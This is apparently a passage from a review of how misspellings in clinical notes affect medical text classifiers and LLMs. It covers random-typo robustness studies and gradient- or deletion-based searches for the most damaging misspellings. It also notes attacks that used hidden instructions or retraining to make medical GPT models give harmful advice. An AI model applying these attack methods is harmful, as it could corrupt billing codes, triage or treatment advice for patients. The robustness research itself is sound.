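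Tests with staged consultations show scribes' errors in more detail. *One note in three* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues, lists 618 findings of error, some overlapping, in notes from three commercial scribes. In one case, described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint, then chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the spica as applied. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of scribes that the provincial government had recommended and found that they regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

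As scribes replace typing, non-word errors will probably become rarer and correctly spelt wrong words more common. A dictionary-based count like the Brazilian one would then find fewer errors, even if records contained more false statements. The change may make word-count classifiers less accurate because a false "demyelination", like other real-word errors, can count towards the wrong diagnosis.

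## Tests with randomly placed misspellings

Random-error tests estimate how much misspellings would harm a classifier in ordinary use, and their results conflict. In one study, a single small change to a sentence lowered models' scores by up to nine points. In another, the researchers damaged the text far more heavily, yet more than half of the scores held steady or improved. Much of the conflict comes from the researchers' choices about how many errors to add, which words to misspell and what kind of text to use. Researchers also used random misspellings in one arm of a study of billing-code classifiers, in spelling-correction work on MIMIC-III notes, and in studies of patients' messages.

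### Short clinical sentences

*Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) tested three language models trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-III. ClinicalBERT and ClinicalXLNet split text into subwords, while ClinicalELMo builds each word from its characters. All three were strong models for clinical text at the time but are now several generations old.

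The models performed four tasks, none of which was diagnosis. They had to mark the patients, treatments and outcomes in abstracts of clinical trials; name the relation between two items in a patient report, such as a test and the problem it revealed; decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; and rate how similar two sentences are. A program introduced up to four small changes into each sample, all of the same kind. It deleted, inserted, repeated or swapped letters, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, substituted a common misspelling from a Wikipedia list, or changed the capitalisation.

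The table gives the average score with no changes, with at most one and with at most four.

| Task (measure) | ClinicalBERT | ClinicalXLNet | ClinicalELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking trial details (F1) | 73.6 → 67.5 → 61.6 | 77.7 → 70.3 → 65.5 | 69.4 → 64.3 → 58.8 |
| Naming relations (F1) | 73.2 → 68.6 → 63.1 | 74.1 → 69.2 → 63.7 | 69.5 → 65.4 → 60.4 |
| Comparing two sentences (accuracy) | 82.4 → 76.0 → 70.2 | 85.1 → 78.4 → 74.3 | 78.5 → 73.8 → 68.8 |
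| Rating similarity (correlation with human ratings × 100) | 83.7 → 75.6 → 70.7 | 85.9 → 77.0 → 73.0 | 77.4 → 71.2 → 66.8 |

One change lowered performance by 4 to 9 points, and four changes lowered it by 9 to 13. The first change lowered it about as much as the next three combined, and in one case more than twice as much. The model was probably already close to a different answer on some samples, so almost any change was enough to switch it. Its answers on the remaining samples were likely more stable.

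The averages combine types of change that had different effects. When ClinicalBERT compared two sentences, single-letter edits lowered its accuracy from 82.4% to between 76% and 77%, and common misspellings from Wikipedia lowered it to 73.9%. Random edits may therefore understate the harm from real errors, although a list from Wikipedia is not a sample of what clinicians type. Changing capital letters, which is not a misspelling, lowered accuracy to 75.2%.

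In one sentence pair, the first sentence reported no remaining symptoms and the second reported severe abdominal pain. ClinicalBERT correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, but labelled it neutral after the program swapped two letters in each of two words, giving "symtpoms" and "seveer". A reader could still see the conflict from "no", "pain" and the recognisable "symtpoms". However, the pair is only ten words long, so the model had little other context to use.

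ClinicalELMo lost the fewest points on every task, with either one change or four. Moradi and colleagues suggest that its character-based design helped, which would make sense because such models keep part of a misspelt word's original letter sequence. But ClinicalELMo had the lowest scores both before any changes and after four. A hospital choosing among the three models would have done better with ClinicalXLNet, even for badly misspelt text.

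To check that people could still read the altered texts, the researchers asked ten participants with medical training to judge 50 of them. Thirty came from methods that should preserve the meaning, which included all the changes to letters and some changes to whole words, such as writing out an abbreviation. By majority vote, 87% of these thirty were understandable and meant the same as the original, 3% had changed in meaning, and the vote was tied on the other 10%. The participants did not attempt the models' tasks, so the result does not show how often the changes would also have altered a clinician's answer.

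### Patient descriptions with several clues

Misspellings should do less harm in longer texts that contain several clues to the same answer. *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification* (Sadi, Khan and Saber, 2024) tested diagnosis from this kind of text. Its classifiers used a patient's age, sex, history and symptoms to list every disease that might be responsible (a differential diagnosis). The patients came from DDXPlus, which contains about 1.3 million artificial cases covering 49 diseases, mostly with coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. DDXPlus stores each case as answers to a fixed set of 223 questions, so the researchers wrote a template sentence for each question and joined the sentences into a report in the patient's voice.

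For the typo test, a program picked half of the history and symptom sentences in each of 4,836 reports and put at least one typo in each short sentence it picked and several in longer ones. The researchers acknowledged that real text rarely contains so many errors and said they had made the test difficult on purpose.

| Model | F1, clean reports | F1, with typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4 | 93.7 |
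| DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) | 97.0 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa (BERT's design with improved training) | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| BERT further trained on discharge summaries | 97.4 | 93.6 |

The losses of 3 to 4 points are smaller than most that Moradi and colleagues measured after a single change, even though these reports contained many more errors. Training on medical text made no visible difference, since the model trained on discharge summaries lost as much as ordinary BERT.

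On clean reports, BERT's list left out the patient's disease in 0.06% of cases, or about 3 of the 4,836. With typos, it left the disease out in 1.92%, or about 93. RoBERTa's misses rose from about 3 to 45. A doctor who used either model's list to decide which tests to order would still find the right disease on it nearly every time, but the typos multiplied the misses by at least fifteen.

Redundancy probably explains most of the resilience. In a separate test, Sadi and colleagues deleted between half and all of the medical history from each report, and BERT's F1 score fell by only about half a point, to 96.9. Since the model performed almost as well with whole sentences missing, a few misspelt words in them were unlikely to matter much. The templates also helped, because every patient with a given symptom reported it in much the same sentence, which the model could recognise from the words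 that remained intact.

With a doctor's help, the researchers also wrote 100 new descriptions of patients with the same diseases, using different wording, ordinary paragraphs instead of templates, and some symptoms absent from the training data. BERT's F1 score on these was 63.7, a drop of about 34 points, compared with 4 for the typos. The typo result applies to a model working on text that closely resembles its training data, and it may not hold for the freer way real patients write.

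Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested much newer models on another artificial medical task. The seven "decision models" were small language models that write no text, with 0.4 billion to 27 billion parameters. Given a description and a list of allowed answers, they return a probability for each answer in a single step, which takes little enough computation that they can sort large numbers of incoming cases. The medical task, one of five in the paper, was to sort 300 short emergency vignettes into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. Each vignette mixed clinical signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40, with neutral filler, and a third also contained an alarming detail of no diagnostic value. On clean text, the two smallest models sorted only 49% and 62% of the vignettes correctly, while the other five sorted between 90% and 100% correctly.

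One vignette describes a 31-year-old man with a sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A four-billion-parameter model estimated a 0.987 probability that he needed immediate care. Delaunay then deleted one word at a time, and no single deletion changed the probability by as much as 0.01. "Droop", "slurred" and "sudden" all suggest a stroke, so losing any one of them had little effect. A misspelling would probably have done no more harm than a deletion, unless the model split the misspelled word into pieces that suggested something else. As in the invented heart-failure classifier, the label could change only if a second or third clue were lost too.

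The audit's typo test altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the longer content words. At 20%, accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points. Adding an irrelevant sentence, or removing capitals and punctuation, changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Most of the audit's tasks were not medical, and the main text gives no separate figure for triage. Typos should affect vignettes with as many clues as the stroke case less than most other texts, at least for the larger models.

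The test was easier than real typing in two ways. It left "no", "not", "never" and "without" intact, so it could not produce an error like "now chest pain" for "no chest pain". It also changed only words of three letters or more, which probably spared figures such as blood pressure. However, Delaunay warns that some rare medical terms became unreadable at the 20% level, and a clinician might have struggled with those too.

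As with the rewritten patient reports, wording could matter more than spelling. When asked whether a patient required immediate care, the models also answered yes for most of the urgent patients, which the answer key counted as wrong. Specifying in the question that only patients in need of life-saving treatment counted raised accuracy by 15 to 25 points in the five models that had at least three billion parameters and answered both versions. In the system for searching trial tables, spelling mattered more than wording, probably because the system had to match terms exactly.

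### Damage that raises the score

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that damaged text harmed large language models less than they had expected. They tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. All three models classified the sentiment of tweets as positive or negative and sorted medical abstracts into three disease categories. GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. Each test used 1,000 texts. Neither classification task used medical records, and abstracts are edited prose that usually states the main topic more than once.

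The researchers added typos to the texts, replaced words with others that sound the same ("inn" for "in"), or deleted words, each at three levels. The typo levels were 10%, 30% and 50%, which the article describes in one place as a share of all characters and in another as a share of words. These levels are high under either reading. Even 10% of words is about the highest rate reported for medical records, and the program altered 20% to 50% of the letters in each word it chose. In "carcinoma" that means two to four letters, whereas a typist's slip usually affects one.

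The score improved in 38 of 270 comparisons with the undamaged text and was stable in 113, meaning it fell by less than 5% of its original value. Together these make up 56% of the comparisons. The score fell by between 5% and 50% in another 104 and by more than half in the remaining 15.

The total of 270 overstates the amount of evidence. It counts each of the 72 combinations of model, task, and type and level of damage several times, once for every measure, such as accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Joshi and colleagues also give a breakdown by type of damage that counts each combination once.

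| Type of damage | Improved | Stable | Fell | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

In this count, typos never caused a collapse, and 15 of the 24 typo tests had a stable or better score. All four collapses followed word deletions. This seems to contradict the earlier results of Moradi and colleagues, in which ClinicalBERT's score fell less when a word was deleted from a pair of sentences (4.1 points) than when a letter was deleted (5.6 points). The results may differ because Moradi and colleagues deleted few words, discarded texts that no longer made sense and corrected any label that no longer fitted. Joshi and colleagues deleted up to half of the words, and some of the resulting texts may have been impossible for anyone to label.

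GPT accounted for 12 of the 15 collapses but also for 34 of the 38 improvements, while BlueBERT had none of either. So GPT was less predictable than the other models rather than simply weaker. Some of the variation may be unrelated to the misspellings. Any rise, however small, counted as an improvement, and with 1,000 texts a small rise can be due to chance. Language models that run on a company's servers can also give different answers to the same input. Delaunay avoided this problem by running the decision models on a local machine, where repeated requests gave identical results.

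In the main text of their article, Joshi and colleagues do not say which version of GPT they used. They submitted the article in September 2025, so the original results must come from a version available by then. These results are weak evidence about the models that hospitals can use at the end of 2026.

Damage to a text can improve a model's score, as one abstract about gallbladder cancer shows. The dataset categorised the abstract as digestive system disease, but the language model chose neoplasm, the category for tumours, when given the clean text. When the researchers altered key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the correct category. The article does not say whether the alteration was a typo, a sound-alike word or a deletion.

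The text supports both labels, since gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, but the dataset allows only one. On clean text, the words for cancer apparently influenced the model more than "gallbladder" did, and altering them reduced that influence. Joshi and colleagues describe "cancer" as a distractor and suggest that this mechanism explains some of the improvements. They propose running several altered copies of a text through a model and combining the answers. However, the alteration removed some of the evidence for a label that most doctors would accept, without improving the model's grasp of the abstract. In a system meant to find cancer patients, the same alteration could have caused a missed case.

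As with the film reviews in *Adv-BERT*, the effect depended on which words were misspelled. When the researchers inspected individual abstracts, they found that misspelling words like "in" or "off" usually had no effect, while misspelling the medical terms that decided the category lowered performance. In the question-answering task, scores also tended to fall as the proportion of medical terms among the misspelled words rose.

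### Heavily misspelt posts and uncertain predictions

A classifier that makes more errors on misspelt text would be less dangerous if it also indicated which answers to distrust. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on the task of deciding whether the writer of a Reddit post showed signs of stress. The posts averaged a little over 100 tokens and came from forums on subjects such as anxiety, abuse and money problems, so the study concerns mental health but not clinical notes.

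Their system combines BERT with a Llama model that analyses each post for symptoms, emotions and patterns of thought. Each part supplies evidence for and against stress, and the system reports high uncertainty when the total evidence is small. On clean posts, its accuracy was 83.5%. When a wrong prediction and a right one were compared at random, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 52% to 58% for two common ways of estimating uncertainty.

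The researchers then gave every character a fixed chance, from 5% to 25%, of being deleted, swapped, replaced or followed by an extra one. The share of misspelt words is much higher than these rates. If each letter has a 5% chance of damage, a five-letter word has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of containing at least one error. At 25% per letter the chance is 76%, so most words in the post are misspelt.

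All the models got worse as misspellings increased, though the new system did comparatively well. Its wrong predictions remained more uncertain than its right ones, but the uncertainty of the right ones rose too. A clinic that sent all uncertain cases to staff would therefore catch many of the errors, but staff would also review more posts that the system had labelled correctly. Ruan and colleagues did not test the lower misspelling rates typical of medical records, where the trade-off might be better.

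*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* presents 3,600 sets of artificial patient descriptions at three levels of noise, but most of the noise consists of digressions, hesitations and everyday wording rather than misspellings. In one example, a patient with irritated skin digresses about a past sunburn at the beach. A poor score on such text could come from its length and irrelevant details even if every word were spelt correctly.

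### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies. None of them measured how many redundant clues their texts contained, so the entries in that column are judgements based on the kind of text.

| Study | Task | Text length | Error level | Redundancy of clues | Effect of typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moradi and colleagues | comparing two sentences | two sentences | one to four changes | low | accuracy down 5 to 7 points with one change, 10 to 12 with four |
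| Sadi and colleagues | differential diagnosis | one sentence per symptom or item of history | typos in half of these sentences | high | F1 down 3 to 4 points |
| Joshi and colleagues | sentiment, disease category, question answering | tweets, abstracts, notes | 10% to 50% | low in tweets, higher in abstracts | stable or better in 15 of 24 tests |
| Delaunay | triage and four other tasks | a few sentences (triage) | 5% to 20% of longer content words | high in triage | accuracy down 3 to 11 points at 20%, not specific to triage |
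| Ruan and colleagues | signs of stress | about 100 tokens | 5% to 25% of characters | moderate | worse for every model as errors increased |

Redundancy in the text explains much of the contrast between the first two rows. The correct label for a pair of short sentences may depend on two or three words, and a single typo has a fair chance of hitting one. A patient report with a dozen symptoms can have several words misspelled and still point to the same diseases. The number of possible answers seems to matter less, since the classifier choosing among 49 diseases lost fewer points than the models choosing among three labels.

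Some tests also introduce more error than their descriptions suggest. In a ten-word text like the "symtpoms" pair, "one change" misspells 10% of the words. At the 1% rate found in Brazilian patient histories, only about one such text in ten would contain any misspelling. If every sentence pair had ten words and behaved like the average in the test, ClinicalBERT's expected loss at that rate would be about 0.6 points instead of 6.3. At a 10% rate it would be about 5 points, because some pairs would contain no errors and others would contain several. The study's large losses are therefore compatible with small average losses in well-typed records. They measure the effect on texts that contain an error, which is what matters to the patients concerned.

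A score can also stay stable when misspellings make some predictions wrong and others right, so the "stable" results of Joshi and colleagues may include many changed predictions. They count a model as stable even if its accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, which means it mislabels 30 more texts in every 1,000.

It is less clear how much better newer models handle misspellings. Altering 20% of the words in a ten-word text means altering two. Two changes lowered the scores of the models tested in 2021 by 6 to 10 points, close to the 3 to 11 points that Delaunay reports for small models from 2026. The tasks and texts differ too much for a firm comparison, but these results give no reason to assume that a model is safe just because it is new. Size may matter more than age, since larger Gemma models repaired more typos in dictionary definitions.

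None of the five studies tested a current frontier model on real clinical notes. Moradi and colleagues used real hospital text but tested much older models, ClinicalBERT (2019) and ClinicalXLNet (2020). The newest models in the five studies classified artificial vignettes, and even the largest of these models can run on a single desktop computer.

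## Tests that search for the most damaging misspellings

Worst-case tests produce much larger drops in performance than random-error tests because a program picks the misspellings that do the most harm to a particular model. In a study of billing codes, thirty chosen misspellings reduced a classifier's precision by more than four times as much as thirty misspellings of random words. Such results are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary typing errors, but they show how badly a model can fail on a note that a clinician could still read, and which words its output depends on.

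### How the search works

A typical search starts by ranking the words in a text by their influence on the model's output. If the program can only send texts to the model and read the results, it deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If it can also read the model's internal numbers, it can calculate a gradient, which estimates for every word at once how much a small change in the numbers representing that word would increase the model's error. The program then generates plausible misspellings of an influential word, for example by dropping a letter or replacing one with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. It runs the model on each version and keeps the most damaging one. It repeats this with other words until the model's label changes or it reaches a fixed limit, such as thirty words.

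In the invented heart-failure classifier, the effect of misspellings depends heavily on which words they change. Suppose a note contains 200 different words, of which only "dyspnea", "orthopnea" and "edema" affect the output. Two misspellings flip the label only if one is in "dyspnea" and the other is in "orthopnea" or "edema". Only 2 of the 19,900 possible pairs of words meet this condition, so a random-error test would almost never find a flip. A search would misspell "dyspnea" first, because deleting it lowers the log-odds most, and then "orthopnea", which would flip the label.

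The search for damaging misspellings comes from general text classification. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) used gradients to find character changes that would mislead a character-based news classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. People sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% compared with 87.5%). *TextBugger* (2018) misled commercial sentiment services from Amazon and Microsoft, which showed that a search could also work without access to a model's internals.

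### Thirty misspellings in a discharge summary

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Raja and Tuwani, 2020) applied this kind of test to a classifier that assigns billing codes. The classifier read discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, which averaged about 1,400 tokens, and assigned the 50 most common codes from ICD-9, an older edition of the international list of diagnoses and procedures. It was a convolutional network, a design that predates BERT. It slid pattern detectors along the text, as CharacterBERT slides filters along a word, and kept only each detector's strongest response.

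The researchers trained the network on 8,067 summaries and ran the search on 1,725 others. They measured top-five precision, the share of the network's five highest-ranked codes that human coders had also assigned. The program used gradients to choose the most influential words in one version of the test and chose words at random in the other.

| Misspelt words | Precision, chosen words | Relative loss | Precision, random words | Relative loss |
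|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | – | 0.62 | – |
| 10 | 0.549 | 11% | 0.592 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.462 | 25% | 0.574 | 7% |
| 30 | 0.377 | 39% | 0.567 | 9% |

Misspelling thirty chosen words cut precision from 0.62 to 0.377, a drop of 39%, while misspelling thirty random words cut it to 0.567, a drop of 9%. On average, about three of the top five codes were right on clean text, and fewer than two were right after the chosen words were misspelled. The program changed only 30 of about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 2%, which is within the range of error rates reported for real records. The losses from chosen words were still growing steadily at thirty, where the researchers stopped for lack of computing power.

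In the random version, the program picked a word at random, then tried every misspelling of it and kept the most damaging one, so only the choice of word was random. Raja and Tuwani concluded from the small losses that the network was somewhat robust to natural typos. Fully random typos might have caused even smaller losses.

One summary described a coronary bypass patient. The search changed "coronary artery disease, hyperlipidemia, anxiety" to "conronary atery disease, hyperlipdiemia, anxiety" and made similar changes elsewhere, up to a limit of twenty words. Before the changes, the top five codes were all correct: the bypass, the use of a heart-lung machine, coronary artery disease, high blood lipids and high blood pressure. Afterwards, only the heart-lung machine remained, alongside four new codes for tube feeding, a transfusion, an ultrasound of the heart and atrial fibrillation, none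 of which the coders had assigned.

Some of the changes improved the output. In a summary where the search turned "tube feeds" into "ttube fees", among other changes, precision rose from 0.2 to 0.8. In the top five, correct codes for heart failure, high blood pressure and the insertion of a breathing tube replaced wrong ones for tube feeding, a urinary infection and lung inflammation from inhaled food. The program did not reject misspellings that improved the output. Raja and Tuwani point out that rejecting them would have lowered the average further, so thirty misspellings could produce a result worse than 0.377.

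### The part played by the "unknown" symbol

Much of the damage came from how the researchers prepared the text. They replaced every word that occurred fewer than three times in the training summaries with a single "unknown" symbol. Most misspellings of "hyperlipidemia" are that rare, so the network received the same symbol for nearly all of them. The program's choice of misspelling usually mattered only when it produced another known word, such as "fees" for "feeds". In effect, the search blanked out up to thirty of the most informative words in each summary.

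Repeating a word also gives some protection in this design, because one correctly spelt mention can still trigger the detector. The search overcame this by misspelling several mentions. In one summary, it changed "tracheostomy" to "tacheostomy" in two passages.

A later experiment supports the explanation. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification* (2023), Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad tested a convolutional network that sorted pathology reports by type of cancer. They misspelt the names of three of its categories ("breast", "leukemia/lymphoma" and "sarcoma") wherever these occurred, without searching for the most damaging misspellings. They tried swapping neighbouring letters, deleting one letter, shuffling all the letters, and shuffling all but the first and last. The F1 score fell from 0.962 to 0.923 in all four cases, which corresponds to about 50 more mislabelled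 reports out of 1,272. The results suggest that the network handled a word with one missing letter no better than a fully shuffled one, although a person would find the former much easier to read.

Fatehi and colleagues also replaced all the category names in the reports with the word "breast", and the score fell to 0.377. This test altered more words, so the comparison is rough, but the result fits the earlier point that a wrong word from the model's vocabulary does more harm than a missing one.

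Raja and Tuwani expected models that split words into pieces to fail too, because these models learn the pieces from correctly spelt text. Later tests of such models support this prediction.

### Misspellings and synonyms in BERT-based models

Mondal (2021), in *BBAEG*, tested six classifiers that decided whether a sentence or tweet reported a harmful effect of a drug. Five were versions of BERT, and the sixth, HAN, was an older kind of network. Mondal's program ranked words by the effect of deleting them. For each important word, it tried synonyms, then misspellings, then writing numbers as words. The table gives the results for the sentences, with all these changes allowed.

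| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 83% | 31% | 11% |
| BERT | 85% | 54% | 13% |
| RoBERTa | 86% | 70% | 23% |
| SciBERT (trained on scientific papers) | 88% | 50% | 8% |
| BioBERT (trained on biomedical papers) | 87% | 45% | 7% |
| ClinicalBERT (trained on hospital notes) | 81% | 50% | 19% |

HAN and BioBERT were right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing between the two possible labels. They did this badly because the program looked for changes that led to the wrong label. Accuracy this low would be surprising if the changes had merely made the text harder to process.

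Mondal also tested each kind of change separately on two of the models. Scrambling letters lowered accuracy by about 38 points on average, and substituting synonyms lowered it by about 35. The scrambled words included "clpazoine" for clozapine, an antipsychotic drug, and "schizoerhpnia" for schizophrenia, which look less like typing slips than most errors in real notes do. Two biomedical experts found the misspelt texts less natural than those with synonyms. In a sample that mixed all the kinds of change, they still correctly classified 94% of the tweets and 90% of the sentences.

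In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) ran several search programs, including HotFlip and TextBugger, on four BERT-based models and five tasks. Changes to letters lowered scores by 21 points on average, and changes to whole words by 18.9. As in Mondal's study, misspellings did slightly more harm than synonyms. Moradi and Samwald suggest this is because the models split misspelt words into unfamiliar pieces.

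Some of the altered texts contained far more errors than real records do. In one pair of sentences about a patient who denied being short of breath, the program misspelt 6 of the 18 words, producing errors such as "shotrness", "diffculty braething" and "Pattient". No study of medical records has found a third of the words misspelt. BioBERT rated the altered sentences' similarity at 3 out of 5, when the correct rating was 4.5, although the pair is still easy to understand.

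The difference in damage between chosen and random errors may be smaller in short texts, because a random error is more likely to hit an important word in a sentence or two than in a 1,400-token summary. When Bio-ClinicalBERT, a model trained partly on hospital notes, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the letter-changing searches lowered its accuracy by 15 to 19 points. In the random-error test by Moradi and colleagues, a similar model lost 12 points on this kind of task with up to four changes. This comparison is only rough because the two tests used different numbers of changes.

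However, a search can also find damaging misspellings in long texts. In *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries* (2020), Wang, Park and colleagues used ClinicalBERT to predict from discharge summaries whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A search that could misspell up to 4%, 8% or 16% of the words changed more predictions as the limit rose. A separate search that replaced whole words lowered accuracy from 67% to 48% when it could change 4% of them.

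Two other studies are harder to compare with these. *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* (2019) introduced Clinical-Attacker, a program for attacking models that infer diseases from MIMIC-III notes. Patients often have several diseases, so the program had to work on models that assign many labels at once, whereas most earlier searches assumed a single label. The paper reports that Clinical-Attacker could easily alter the predictions while preserving the medical meaning, but that description would fit synonyms as well as misspellings.

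Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, used only synonyms. They compared a medical version of BERT with older methods on patients' descriptions of lung disease, and all the models were 99.98% accurate on clean text. The search succeeded on 76.8% of the texts with BERT, but on only 5.2% with a combination of three older models. Nearly perfect accuracy on clean text therefore did not predict how a model would perform in a worst-case test. The descriptions contained odd insertions such as "anticeremonial healthy", so the exact figures may not apply to real patients' messages.

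### Large language models

Researchers have also searched for typos that reduce LLMs' accuracy, mostly on general tasks. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) found that typos selected this way lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems and general-knowledge questions. Typos found using Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, also lowered the accuracy of larger models. An attacker might therefore be able to find typos that cause errors in a hospital's LLM without access to that model.

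Obadinma and Zhu (2025) included medical exam questions in the tests they report in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. They asked each model to give its confidence along with its answer, for example "B, 80%". Some of their searches deleted each word in turn to see how the stated confidence changed, then altered the words whose deletion had the largest effect. This requires only the model's written replies, so it works even on models whose internals are secret. The searches lowered confidence and often changed the answer as well. The largest effects were a 30% drop in average confidence and changes to up to 100% of the correct answers, but these are maxima across several methods, some of which replaced words or added phrases instead of introducing typos. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken.

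Random typos seem to affect LLMs much less. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4's F1 score on clinical questions stayed at 0.84 after three changes to letters. That result doesn't contradict the searches, because the test didn't choose changes for the damage they would do. Alkaeed's own experiments used synonyms and changes in sentence structure, so they don't show how newer medical LLMs would respond to deliberately chosen misspellings. None of the studies described here searched for the most damaging misspellings with a current frontier model reading clinical notes.

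### How far the results apply to ordinary errors

Random misspellings lower accuracy less than searched ones partly because they also correct some wrong predictions. In *perturber* (2026), for example, swapping easily confused words in school science questions changed about fifty of each LLM's answers but left its accuracy nearly the same. A search is meant to keep only the changes that make a correct prediction wrong.

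A model that rarely fails in ordinary use can also fail often in a worst-case test because the search tries many misspellings of each note. If a single random typo had a 2% chance of flipping a note's label, a program that tried thirty such typos one at a time would have a 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, chance of finding at least one that worked, even without ranking the words. In practice the figure would be lower, because some notes are so clear-cut that none of the thirty would work.

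*AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested AI models that assess photographs of skin lesions by inserting a word for the wrong diagnosis, rather than by misspelling words. Accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly zero. The researchers describe this as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability, not an estimate of how often such failures would happen.

A search for the most damaging misspellings checks only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so it may miss a worse one. The damage it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible damage, not an upper bound. Ordinary errors of the same kind and number will usually do much less damage than the search finds.

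Everyday misspellings probably do less damage than the ones the search found, but how much less depends on whether they resemble random errors. If a diagnosis depends on five particular words in a 1,400-word summary, thirty randomly placed errors have about a 10% chance of hitting at least one of them, and about three chances in a billion of hitting all five. But clinicians don't misspell words at random, and the long medical terms they struggle with are often the most informative. A doctor who can't spell "tracheostomy" may get it wrong at every mention, as the search did. The damage from everyday misspellings in such summaries therefore probably lies between the two columns of Raja and Tuwani's table, nearer the random one.

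A search may also find changes that alter a text's meaning, because altering the meaning is an effective way to change the label. If a program turned "no chest pain" into "now chest pain", a new label might be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced this risk by forbidding changes that produced an existing word, whereas Raja and Tuwani's search could produce existing words such as "fees". Moradi and colleagues concluded that people need to check the output of some methods for altering text.

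Even if the percentages don't carry over to daily use, the words that a search picks are useful because they show what a model depends on. A billing classifier can reasonably depend on "hyperlipidemia" and "tracheostomy". But in one of Moradi and Samwald's examples, BioBERT no longer classified a sentence as describing a treatment after the program misspelt "testing", "received", "capsule" and "placebo", even though the drug name, methylphenidate, was intact. A developer who saw many such cases might suspect that the model relied more on the typical wording of drug trials than on the names of drugs.

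### Who might alter a record on purpose

Raja and Tuwani say that a "malicious adversary" could use their search, and the most likely motive is money. They cite an estimate that preventable billing errors cost Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, $31.6 billion in the 2018 financial year. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Samuel Finlayson, a researcher at Harvard and MIT, explained that some doctors and hospitals already bill for more expensive procedures than they performed, and that insurers use AI to catch them. He expected people to learn to alter claims so that the AI accepted them. He thought it far less plausible that someone would alter a diagnosis to kill a patient, because more effective methods exist.

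Wang and colleagues add that outside companies often produce clinical summaries from dictation, which gives more people a chance to change the text. Computing power would not be an obstacle either, since Raja and Tuwani's program processed 1,725 summaries in 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics processor, or 17 to 33 seconds each.

Matthew Lungren of Stanford University found these scenarios far-fetched, telling Axios that "there are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". The experiments partly support his view. Raja and Tuwani's search made the codes wrong without steering them towards any particular code, and a hospital would gain little from a random mixture of codes for tube feeding and transfusions. Fraud would require a specific, better-paid code, which is harder to produce. Heavy use of misspellings may also attract attention. Wang and colleagues found noticeably more misspelt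 words in the altered summaries than in the originals, and the difference grew as the search changed more of the text.

Someone who can edit an LLM's instructions does not need misspellings to manipulate it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attempts to make GPT models prescribe ibuprofen more often, order unnecessary scans and discourage COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers added hidden instructions or retrained the models, without changing the spelling in the patients' notes.

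Misspellings do give a fraudster one advantage, because "hyperlipdiemia" is hard to tell from an honest mistake, whereas an invented diagnosis in a signed note is evidence of fraud.

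## Effects on diagnosis, triage and treatment advice

A misspelling that changes a label harms a patient only if the new label changes what someone does. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the label. A smaller group of studies measured the advice that a large language model gives about a patient's care. In the best-known of these, typos changed the advice more often than asking the model the same question again did. But some changes were toward more care and others toward less, and typos reduced the recommended care less than almost any other alteration the researchers tried.

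### From a changed label to a patient

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that her "chset" has felt tight since breakfast, and the urgency classifier doesn't recognize the word as "chest" and files the message as routine. A nurse who opens it the next afternoon will understand it at once, but the misspelling will have delayed the patient's care.

A wrong suggested diagnosis appears on the screen, where a doctor who has examined the patient can compare it with what the patient said. A wrong billing code goes first to a coder or an insurer, who may never meet the patient, and it can mislead another doctor years later if it stays in the patient's history. A missed alert is the hardest error to catch because nothing appears on the screen. If a program that scans notes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, misses a case because of a misspelling, staff have to notice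 the signs themselves.

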